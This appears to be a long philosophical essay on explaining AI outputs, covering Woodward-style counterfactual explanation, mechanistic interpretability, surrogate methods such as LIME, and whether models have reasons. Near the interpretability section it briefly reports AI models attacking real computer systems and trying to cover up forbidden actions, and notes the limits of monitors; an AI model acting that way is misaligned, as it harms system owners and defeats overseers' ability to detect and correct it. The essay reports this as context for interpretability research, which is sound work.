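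The researchers also did not test whether the written explanations were faithful. They had asked ChatGPT for convincing explanations and told it which considerations people find convincing. The contradiction between the two presents is a good reason to think the review is fake, and any reader can check it. But ChatGPT might have pointed out the contradiction even if it had played no part in the classification.

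## Explanation as showing how the model produced the output

The contradiction between the two presents may be an excellent reason to think that the review is fake, but if it played no part in ChatGPT's classification, it isn't why ChatGPT classified the review as fake. Defenders of the process view think the same holds for every output. They say an explanation is a true account of how the model produced the output, whether or not the output is true, well supported or even sensible.

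Outputs that nobody would defend make the best case for this view. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Our beliefs about apples and phones count against that output, but they don't explain why CLIP returned it. The researchers traced the error to neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They could then predict that other labels would also cause CLIP to misclassify objects, a weakness that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed. Kästner and Crook ask us to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

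A model can produce correct outputs in equally strange ways. Anglers like to be photographed holding tench, and one image classifier learned to recognise the fish by the fingers around it. A zoologist could give an impeccable argument that the fish in the picture is a tench without explaining why the classifier got the answer right. Anyone who took that argument for the explanation would not expect the classifier to fail on a tench in a pond, where there are no fingers to detect.

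### What would have happened otherwise

Many true statements about how a model produced an output don't explain it. For example, current flowed through a chip, but that would be true whatever the output was. To identify the statements that do explain an output, Stefan Buijsman draws on the manipulationist theory of explanation developed by James Woodward, a philosopher of science. On this theory, we explain something by showing how it would have been different if other things had been different.

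Under Woodward's definition, an explanation of why *Y* has the value *y* consists of a generalisation about how *Y* changes with another variable *X*, and a statement that *X* has the value *x*. Both must be at least approximately true, and the generalisation must give *y* when *X* is *x*. It must also correctly give a different value of *Y* for at least one other value that an intervention could set *X* to. An intervention is a change to *X* that affects *Y* only through *X*.

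Buijsman adapts this to a model *b* that receives the input *X*₁. A generalisation *G* explains the output if

*G*(*X*₁) = *b*(*X*₁) ± δ

and there is at least one other input *X*₂ for which

*G*(*X*₂) = *b*(*X*₂) ± δ, where *b*(*X*₂) ≠ *b*(*X*₁).

Here δ is the amount of error we are willing to accept.

For the loan refusal, *G* can be the bank's own formula, which gives our applicant a score of 25, so the bank refuses the loan. If we change her debt from 25 to 20 and keep her income the same, the score becomes 100 − 60 = 40, and the bank approves the loan. The formula gets that case right as well, so it meets the definition. Buijsman recommends presenting the result as a contrast, by saying that the bank refused the loan rather than approving it because her debt was 25 rather than 20.

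An explanation needs both a contrast and a rule. One classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but classified the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This contrast is baffling until we suspect a rule, perhaps that the classifier calls a picture a banana if most of it is yellow. A rule without a contrast isn't enough either. Someone could describe a bird classifier perfectly by listing every picture it labels "robin", but the list wouldn't tell a child who asks why a particular bird is a robin that the reason is its red breast.

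A method called LORE might explain a refusal with the rule that the bank turns down clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and add separately that the bank approves incomes above 900. Buijsman thinks this falls just short of an explanation under the definition, because no single rule covers both the actual case and the alternative, and we don't know what happens at 850. This seems too strict, since joining the two rules gives a generalisation with a gap in it, and the definition requires only one correct alternative.

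The flagpole is less of a problem for this definition than for the inferential view, because what matters here is how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. If a program calculates heights from shadows, the shadow's length does explain the program's output. Likewise, having recently pawned a watch can explain why a bank's model refused someone a loan, whether or not it would explain a default.

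### Deeper explanations

Meeting the definition is easy, so Buijsman adds criteria for when one explanation is deeper than another. Broadly, an explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

Abstract variables help with this. Woodward's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Likewise, "because her score was below 40" is a better explanation of the refusal than "because her score was 25".

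But variables can be too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin. We could say that it pecked because it either saw red or was tickled. This is a worse explanation, even though it covers more cases and is never wrong, because tickling had nothing to do with what happened. Buijsman therefore wants variables to be specific as well, meaning that they leave out whatever is irrelevant to the case. A bank that refuses people for low scores, missing signatures and expired passports could truthfully tell each of them that there was a problem with the application, but they wouldn't learn which problem led to their refusal.

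Two further criteria are accuracy and breadth. "At an income of 50, the bank refuses anyone with a debt above 20" is accurate but narrow, because someone with an income of 65 and a debt of 30 can't learn from it that she would get the loan. An explanation can also cover more than one model. The classifier relied on fingers because fingers and tench went together in its training pictures, which made fingers an easy way to improve its accuracy. The same generalisation, that models learn to use features that go with the label in their training data, explains why a hiring system for engineers might reject women, and it suggests changing the training data as a remedy. A set of rules extracted from a single model can't explain other models in this way or suggest that remedy.

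These criteria can conflict, and Buijsman gives no general way to weigh them against each other. He suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, slightly more accurate one, but how much accuracy we should give up presumably depends on what we want the tree for.

Considering only inputs and outputs has a more basic limitation. The clerk's formula from earlier, which subtracts one and a half times the debt from the income and requires a result of at least 20, gives the same decision as the computer for every possible applicant. By Buijsman's criteria, it is therefore as good an explanation as the formula the computer actually uses. To tell the two apart, we have to look at how the computer gets from input to output.

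### Parts and what they do

Biologists have the same problem with organisms, and they usually solve it by looking for mechanisms. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* takes the maxim of "explaining why by explaining how" from the new mechanists, philosophers of science who study this kind of explanation. A mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and an organisation that makes them jointly produce the thing we want to explain. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms. The heart, for example, is part of the mechanism of circulation and has its own valves and muscle. An explanation stops at parts that people in the field regard as unproblematic, so a cardiologist doesn't continue down to the atoms.

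Researchers find mechanisms by dividing a task into simpler tasks (decomposition) and finding the part of the system that performs each one (localisation). They can then check the result by rebuilding the system from what they think they have learned (recomposition). The loan program decomposes into doubling the income, tripling the debt, subtracting, and comparing the result with 40, and a programmer could point to the line of code for each step. No one writes such lines for a neural network, whose parts take on their roles during training. The useful parts are often groups of neurons spread over several layers.

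Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated pictures that made each neuron in the first five layers respond as strongly as possible, then sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect, such as curves. They traced the connections from the curve neurons back to the input and found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve neurons combine those. About 50,000 of the network's parameters take part, but a few English sentences can describe what they do.

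Pictures of this sort are easy to over-interpret, so the researchers tested whether the neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects. The neurons responded to artificial curves whatever their colour and filling. One of the researchers then set the numbers in an empty network by hand, following the description, and the handmade curve detectors responded to images much as the originals did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that the description would probably have failed if it had been wrong.

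That seems right for curves, but the network outputs a label such as "banana", and describing how its early layers find curves explains little about why it returned that label. Kästner and Crook want researchers to work towards a description of how the whole network is organised. Even a complete description would explain a particular output only when combined with the picture the network was given, just as the bank's formula explains a refusal only when combined with the applicant's figures.

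### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Research of this kind is usually called *mechanistic interpretability*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to specify what explanations in this field must be like. They must be about the network itself, not the surrounding software that searches the web or chooses among possible next words. They must be ontic, meaning that the parts they mention really exist and aren't convenient fictions. They must be causal-mechanistic, following the process from input to output without unexplained gaps. And they must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show them to be wrong.

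This definition is based on the claim that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version the ur-explanation. The word "explanation" is misleading here, because a network's internal computation is what an explanation describes, just as a stomach digests food without containing an explanation of digestion. But their argument needs only the weaker claim that there is a fact about how the network works, which an explanation can get right or wrong.

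This fact lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the model at the stages in between. At every layer *i* of the network, the explanation's value for that stage, **s**ᵢ, must be close to the layer's pattern of activity, **x**ᵢ. The clerk's account of the loan is only behaviourally faithful. For our applicant, the bank's program computes 100 and 75 before its result, while the clerk's version gives 50 and 37.5.

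This difference is arguably very small, since both procedures weigh income against debt in the same proportion, compare the result with a threshold, and differ only in the units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can agree, because they accept that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. How closely the explanation has to match the network depends on what it is for, and someone who needs a guarantee of safety needs a closer match than someone who is curious. Matching can't be the only aim, because a copy of the network would match it perfectly at every layer and explain nothing. A good explanation also has to be shorter than what it explains, in a way that helps people understand it.

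A shorter explanation usually has to describe what patterns of activity stand for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern inside the storm network to represent moist air near the ground, it must carry information about moisture, so that someone could work out the moisture from it. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the forecasts worse. And the pattern must be able to misrepresent the air, so that copying it from a humid afternoon into the network's processing of a dry one makes the network forecast as if the air were humid. A saliency map gives at most some evidence that a network uses an input. Running all three tests requires researchers to change something inside the network and see what happens, in line with Woodward's theory.

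### Whether explanations have to be true

Páez thinks that all this promises too much. If an explanation is whatever states and causes led to an output, then every output trivially has one. If it is a true description that somebody can give, then he thinks opaque models have no explanations. The surrogate models offered as explanations are always false. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a perfectly faithful surrogate would equal the original model, so we wouldn't need the original. Describing the network itself doesn't help either, according to Páez, because many settings of its internal numbers would fit the training data equally well, and no one can verify which of them produced the output.

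This last point is wrong about anyone who has the network's files. Training could have produced many different sets of numbers, but it produced one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can read every value exactly and repeat every experiment. Customers who use a company's model over the internet can't, but only because the company keeps the numbers private. Rudin's argument also doesn't cover every short description, because a description can leave things out without getting anything wrong. For example, "The bank counts debt against people and income in their favour" is true, even though it is much simpler than the bank's program.

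Páez is more convincing about surrogates, which do misrepresent the model. LIME describes a network as if it added up a few weighted inputs, which is not how the network works. In a 2021 article, Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" because they give people the false impression that they understand the model.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates are false but argues that they can still be useful. Scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and the theory behind it treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No real molecules are like this, but a student who learns the law understands something new about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours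 with a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher calls a falsehood of this sort an idealisation if it helps people understand, and he thinks LIME's falsehoods can help in the same three ways.

One benefit of idealisation is simplicity, since people can follow a weighted sum but not a deep network. Another is that setting a factor to zero marks it as unimportant. The ideal gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules, and LIME greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference. Idealisations also direct attention to the pattern that someone cares about. LIME uses only inputs similar to the actual one, so it may treat a factor as irrelevant even though a very large change in it would matter. This narrow focus may help a loan applicant, who can act on the information that a slightly higher income would change the decision.

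Fleisher's argument shows that a false model can give understanding, but not that any particular surrogate does. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails and have a more accurate equation to compare it with, whereas people who use LIME often don't know how far from the case being explained they can trust it. Flagging has a similar weakness. It works for the gas law because a competent physicist knows that the zero is not literally true, but a customer who sees part of a picture greyed out may well believe that the model did not use it. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP, another popular method, can give conflicting results about which inputs mattered most to the same output. He replies that research on these methods is new, and that philosophy of science offers useful ways of thinking about such conflicts.

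Fleisher also limits how wrong a surrogate can be. If a bank tells an applicant that it turned her down because of her low income, Fleisher holds that her income must really have driven the decision. The surrogate may be wrong about how approval varies with income, but it must identify the right factor. This is close to the view that an explanation has to be correct in its central respects. Páez similarly accepts surrogates that are "true enough" but prefers to speak of understanding instead of explanation, so the two disagree more about terminology than about what surrogates can do.

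### Causes or mathematics

Another objection concerns the word "causal". Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* revises the way he and others had applied Woodward's theory. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract set of instructions that many computers can carry out. Causes operate in a particular computer, but a function's input does not cause its output, just as 50 doubled does not cause 100. An explanation of the model, rather than of the machine running it, therefore can't, strictly speaking, mention causes.

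Buijsman thinks we can keep nearly everything else. The output still depends on the input, in that a different input would have led to a different output, and the function the model computes depends on the training data in the same way. For example, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training pictures mostly showed people with lighter skin. Adding more pictures of darker-skinned people reduced the gap.

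Without causes, it is harder to say why explanations run in only one direction. Some philosophers answer that a change in the input determines the output, while a change in the output could come from many inputs. Buijsman objects that counterfactual methods are designed to find the smallest change in the input that gives a desired output. If we keep the applicant's income fixed and count in whole thousands, we can say "if the bank had approved the loan, her debt would have been 20" as definitely as we can say the reverse. He proposes that the direction comes from the order of the program's instructions. Any computer that runs the program must have the debt before it can calculate the score, and changing the score afterwards does not change the debt.

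This doesn't work for every explanation of a model. Suppose one group has a higher rate of a disease than another. A theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues shows that, except in special cases, no test can then meet three common standards of fairness at once. The theorem explains why engineers who fix one kind of unfairness find another, but it isn't a step in a program, so it doesn't come before or after anything. Buijsman concludes that explanations of models get their direction from more than one source.

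It is unclear how much mechanistic explanation loses if he is right. Rabiza treats neurons as abstractions from parts of the hardware, so that the activities in a network are ultimately physical. Páez replies that talk of causes and mechanisms in a network is only an analogy, and that a program may use different physical components each time it runs. But people who ask why the bank refused a loan are usually asking about an event in a particular computer on a particular day, and events have causes. Suppose a faulty memory chip turns the 25 into a 45, and the computer approves the loan. The mathematics of the loan rule can't explain the approval, because the rule requires a refusal. Buijsman sets such cases aside by assuming that nothing malfunctions. With that assumption, the mathematical and causal accounts describe the same steps, and researchers who alter a running network to see what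 happens can report the result either way.

### A complete account of the wrong thing

Inferentialists object instead that even a perfect record of every step between the applicant's figures and the number 25 doesn't settle whether 25 is good or bad. Another bank could use the same formula to measure how much a customer can afford to pay in fees, and it would have the same record for a different judgement. The record explains why the computer returned 25, but not why it judged her a poor risk, which we can't understand without knowing what that judgement implies.

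A defender of the process view can answer part of this by starting and ending the account in the right places. The process that led to the refusal includes the comparison with 40 and the bank's practice of not lending to people below it. An account that includes both explains how the bank came to refuse the loan, and it differs from the account of how the other bank came to charge a fee. It still doesn't give anyone a reason to agree that she is a poor risk, but that is a separate question, which the process view isn't meant to answer.

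The objection is harder to answer for the parts of a network. To say that some neurons detect curves, researchers have to know what a curve is and what would count as mistaking a straight line for one. The test of misrepresentation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt depends on this kind of knowledge, since a pattern can misrepresent moisture only if there is a standard for representing it correctly. So a mechanistic explanation in terms that people understand relies on concepts, and inferentialists will say that we have those concepts only because we know how to reason with them.

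Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar danger. A network may use what they call alien concepts, which matter to its computations but which people can't translate into human terms. Researchers could then follow every step without knowing what the network was tracking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the hope that this is rare, or at least that people can come to understand most of what matters in a network. They don't argue that it is true, but they say mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it and invite others to prove or refute it.

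### How far these accounts reach

For a small enough model, a complete account is possible now. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for when someone has explained a whole model. Every part needs a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is correct, and so does every combination of parts. The second requirement is easy to forget. If we knew only that one piece of the loan program doubles the income and another triples the debt, we wouldn't know whether the program then subtracts or divides. Merry and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for PREDICT, a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. PREDICT is a conventional statistical model and far simpler than a deep network. On their test, though, simplicity is not a matter of the type of model, and a neural network with few connections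 could pass where a huge regression formula fails. (Passing shows that people understand the model, not that the model is right about hearts.)

Researchers can explain only parts of how large language models produce their outputs. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which includes a 2025 study of the geometric structure a model uses in a counting task. The Thread's page begins with the admission that nobody really knows how these models work internally.

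Other tools can be applied to many outputs but explain each one only partially. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the activity in a middle layer of a language model into words for the concepts that the layer represents. It does this by averaging over many positions in many texts, and some of those positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity, fits a separate translation to each group and mostly discards the groups that translate badly. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. A list of concepts may show that a model represented something on the way to its answer, but it doesn't show how the model got from there to the answer.

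The two best-known industrial interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) reports that the Google DeepMind team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact, which is almost exactly what Kästner and Crook recommend. It now favours work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on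 such translations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

None of this refutes the process view, since a standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it yet. But it makes the choice between the definitions matter more. If an explanation has to follow the process from input to output without gaps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, people can explain very few outputs of the largest models. On Woodward's definition they can explain many more, because a rough generalisation that correctly covers one alternative counts as an explanation, though a shallow one.

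The need for explanations has meanwhile grown. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now helps investigate why. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" (his quotation marks) when it acted.

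## Whether an explanation can give the model's reasons

When we want to understand a person's decision, we generally ask for her reasons rather than a description of her brain activity. A loan officer might say that she turned an applicant down because his debts were too high, and that is usually enough for us to judge whether she decided well. Several philosophers think we can explain the outputs of AI models in the same way.

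Much of the disagreement over whether an explanation can give a model's reasons depends on the distinction between normative and motivating reasons, which *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) takes from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on because it seems to them to favour the action, whether or not it does. Someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason but no matching normative reason.

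A reason explanation gives motivating reasons, so it can explain bad decisions as well as good ones. If the loan officer turned the applicant down because she disliked his accent, that was her reason, even though it didn't justify her decision.

### Treating a model as an agent

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends reason explanations of AI with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and its physical make-up. From the design stance, we use what its parts are for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and goals.

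Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. We can predict its next move far more easily by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing the flow of electrons or reading millions of lines of code. If it has 20 or 30 legal moves, we can rank them from best to worst and expect one of the top few. The same assumption explains the move afterwards. If a chess player hears that the computer moved its knight because that gave it the best chance of winning, she has what she needs to judge the move.

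Zerilli thinks that something in machines plays the part of beliefs and desires when we interpret what they do, though he doesn't think machines literally have them. For example, the "beliefs" of a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it acquired in training. One of these generalisations might be that a prisoner is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. If we know a few such rules, we can predict that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender as low-risk.

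The network's "desire" is only to assign a score, and Zerilli concedes that this is rather trivial. He thinks it still matters, because beliefs alone don't determine what anyone will do. A parole officer with a secret tie to a prisoner may believe that the man is dangerous and recommend his release anyway. A network has no such hidden motives, so we can assume that its scores follow from its beliefs.

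According to Zerilli, an explanation like this is often enough for judging whether a decision is justified if it meets two conditions. It must have an intentional structure, which means it cites something like beliefs and goals, and it must let us predict the system's outputs much better than by guessing. The intentional structure keeps the explanation short and meaningful. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that its members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities than from seeing scans of the members' brains during the debate. Predictions let us check whether the explanation is true. If a consideration really led to a decision, we should be able to predict the same decision when that consideration comes up again.

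He also appeals to fairness between people and machines. We accept explanations of this kind from judges and parole board members, whose brains are at least as hard to understand as a neural network, so we need a special reason to demand more from a machine that takes over their job.

His clearest example is an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. The method LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, because the training pictures of wolves usually contained snow. Stated as a reason, the explanation is that the classifier took snow as a sign of a wolf and found snow in the picture. Anyone who knows that snow is not a property of wolves can dismiss the classification without learning anything about the network's layers.

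This works because we already know about wolves. One medical system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. A doctor can't interpret this prediction until she learns that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which improves their chances. Zerilli accepts that some correlations have no known explanation, and that in those cases knowing a system's reason doesn't tell us whether it is a good one. He also accepts that engineers who have to repair a faulty system need to know much more about how it works.

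Zerilli's more damaging concession is that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or goals could do just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. For example, "The bank's formula counts debt against people" is brief and predictive, and it doesn't treat the formula as an agent. Zerilli therefore makes a good case for short explanations that help people predict outputs, but he gives us little reason to call the factors they cite the model's reasons.

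### The manager who disagrees with the system

Baum and colleagues make a different argument that starts from responsibility. Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system to help him choose among applicants, including April, the Black woman from the earlier hiring example. Suppose the system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, and Herbert follows its advice to reject April. He knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. They rely on a widely discussed condition that people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. For example, someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch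 but not for the electrocution.

Herbert's position is worse when he and the system disagree. He has read the ten best applications and put April in his top three, because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have ranked her lower because people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it.

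When Herbert and the system disagree, he could go with whichever has the better track record. Baum and colleagues agree that this sometimes helps, but Herbert's record may be no better or worse than the system's, and it is hard to find out how often anyone has picked the best applicant. Even if such disagreements are rare, there is no point in having the system if Herbert can use its advice only when he already agrees with it.

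An explanation would let Herbert find out what the disagreement is about. He and the system might disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or they might agree on the facts but disagree about how they bear on the recommendation. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree and as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks someone from a rich, well-connected family would be an asset. If he hears only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled something in her favour. He needs to know the role and weight of each consideration.

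This is a convincing case that Herbert needs to know what information the system used and how it used it. It is less clear that knowing this amounts to knowing the system's reasons. Baum and colleagues adopt what they call a functional picture, in which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Read literally, this definition seems to imply that the bank's loan formula has reasons too, since income and debt determine its output.

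They also admit that a network may have no reasoning process, or one that people can't access or understand. In that case they suggest taking the reasons from a surrogate, which may misrepresent the network. If the network marked April down for her postcode and the surrogate marks her down because people like her leave quickly, Herbert will settle the disagreement by weighing a consideration the network never used.

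### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. The argument has this structure:

1. Views of reason explanations fall into two main families, one causal or dispositional and the other interpretative.
2. On views in the causal or dispositional family, a decision-maker's causal or dispositional states have to ground the normative attitude that is typical of motivating reasons, that of taking something to count in favour of a decision.
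3. It is unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude.
4. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns.
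5. Opaque models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.
6. So these methods don't provide reason explanations.

An automatic door illustrates the third step. Something in the door disposes it to open when a person approaches, but the door doesn't take the person's approach to be a good reason for opening. A network has many more internal states, but it is hard to see why more states of the same kind should add up to such an attitude. This shifts the burden of proof to those who think a model can have the attitude, but it doesn't show that no model could. Baum and colleagues would probably reject the second step, because their functional account has no place for an attitude beyond the information's role in producing the output.

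Zerilli doesn't need to contest the third step, because his account is interpretative, but he could resist the fourth and fifth. He holds that if treating a system as having beliefs helps us predict it, we need no further assumptions about what beliefs really are. An answer to a why-question would then be accurate enough if it led to correct predictions. He could add that the risk-rating network does have a recognisable concern, rating prisoners' risk, and recognisable beliefs about which prisoners reoffend.

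Zerilli's reply only partly works for the wolf classifier. If we ask why the classifier treated snow as a sign of a wolf, he can answer that most of the wolves in its training images were in snow, and a person with the same limited experience might give the same reason. But if we ask why it gave the snow more weight than the shape of the animal's head, we can only describe how training led it to use the snow. A person could defend that choice or admit that she was careless, whereas the description of the classifier's training doesn't show its decision in a positive light from any point of view.

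Zerilli could also give up the word "reason" and keep the rest of his view, as his own concession allows. Graff might not mind, since Graff thinks other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, are a better way to understand what these methods give us. Graff's remaining worry is that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on models too much. That worry seems fair in Herbert's case. If he hears that the system was concerned April might leave, he may assume it considered what a concerned manager would, such as the house she has just bought nearby.

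### Standing behind a reason

Zerilli claims there is no basis for thinking that a model's "reasons" are a worse guide to its behaviour than people's reasons are to theirs. Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to support him. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the picture they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had never made.

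Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks this evidence leaves something out. When people state a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't. In follow-up studies, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In another experiment, researchers misled people about which side of a policy question they had taken. Many adopted the new view, and those who had given reasons for it were more likely to still hold it a week later. So a reason that was false when someone gave it can become a true account of how they act later.

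A parole officer who gave age as her reason for a decision would be under pressure to decide by age from then on. An opaque model comes under no such pressure when a separate program explains it. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and an explanation program that reports that the model uses age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the report will lead to some correct predictions, but it will stay false until a programmer notices. Engineers could force the model to follow its explanations, but Peters points out that they would then lose the accuracy that made them choose a complex model.

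This is a real difference, though it helps future applicants more than present ones. If an officer invents a reason today and applies it faithfully from tomorrow, the prisoner she turned down today still hasn't learned why. The experiments are also uncomfortable because the participants were being faithful to preferences that the researchers had planted. Peters also argues that people must be fairly good at acting on their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That is weak evidence, because a prisoner usually can't compare his case with everyone else's. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's, and he knows of no study directly comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

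His point also bears on whether AI systems belong in Sellars's space of reasons as decision-makers. The risk-rating network takes on none of the commitments that Brandom expects of anyone who makes a claim, so if a prisoner challenges his score, a person has to answer for it. The parole board can use the score as a premise, just as a doctor can use the reading on a set of scales, but the network, like the scales, takes no part in the discussion. For now, such outputs enter the space of reasons because people use them as premises and vouch for them. This could change, since Brandom's account doesn't require the speaker to be human. Language models that state reasons in their own words are a harder case.

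### Justifying a decision without explaining it

People may not need a model's motivating reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to give motivating reasons but can't. They regard LIME's formula for a single case as a rationalisation, and recommend asking instead for normative reasons, which people can supply without knowing how the model works. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is similarly doubtful about a legal right to explanation, because satisfying the motives for wanting one requires something that may be impossible to extract from automated systems.

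Babic and colleagues compare assessing an algorithm's decision to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. Likewise, if an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, he should hear how urgent his need is, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how long he would benefit, compared with the patients ahead of him. If the first 50 places all go to older white patients in poor health and the next 50 to younger Black patients in good health, we can see without inspecting the algorithm that the queue is very hard to justify. Babic and colleagues also think that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain the model. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers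 still don't fully know how it relieves pain.

The comparison with drugs works best when only the results matter. Often the reasons for a decision matter too, as some of the paper's own examples show. Babic and colleagues accept that if the trial judge took a bribe, the appeal court would want to know, however good the written opinion was. They also suggest that we may want to rule out race as a factor in the queue whatever the consequences, which is a requirement on the reasons for the decision. Like the agency's letter to Oliver, a sound medical case for Tom's place could hide the fact that the algorithm put him there because he is Black.

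Babic and colleagues say that a justification can draw on the process as well as the outcome. But once the process matters, somebody has to find out what the model responded to, which is much of what people wanted from an explanation. Herbert needs to find this out too. If a colleague tells him that applicants like April tend to leave quickly, he has a normative reason to reject her, but he still doesn't know whether the system ranked her low because of that pattern or because of her race. He therefore doesn't know whether to count the ranking as a second opinion.

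### A reasons vector for each neuron

Finding out what a model responded to may require looking inside it. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer a way to do this that still explains the model in terms of reasons. They use a mathematical theory of epistemic reasons, which are reasons for believing something. The theory treats reasons rather like physical forces. A reason can support several claims at once with different strengths, and reasons combine by addition. This suggests representing each reason as a vector, a list of numbers.

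To apply the theory to a network, researchers first choose a set of situations, such as a thousand pictures with their correct labels. Hornischer and Leitgeb call these possible worlds. A neuron's reasons vector lists how active the neuron is in each world. A proposition, such as "the picture shows a 3", is the set of worlds in which it is true. Suppose we start by giving each world *w* a probability *b*(*w*). If *x*(*w*) is the neuron's activity in that world, the new probability is

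*b*′(*w*) = exp(*x*(*w*)) *b*(*w*) / Σ exp(*x*(*v*)) *b*(*v*)

where the sum runs over all the worlds *v*. Worlds in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition *A* depends on how much this changes the odds of *A*, which are the probability that *A* is true divided by the probability that it is false:

strength = ½ log(new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*)

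A positive strength means that the neuron supports *A*, and a negative one means that it counts against *A*.

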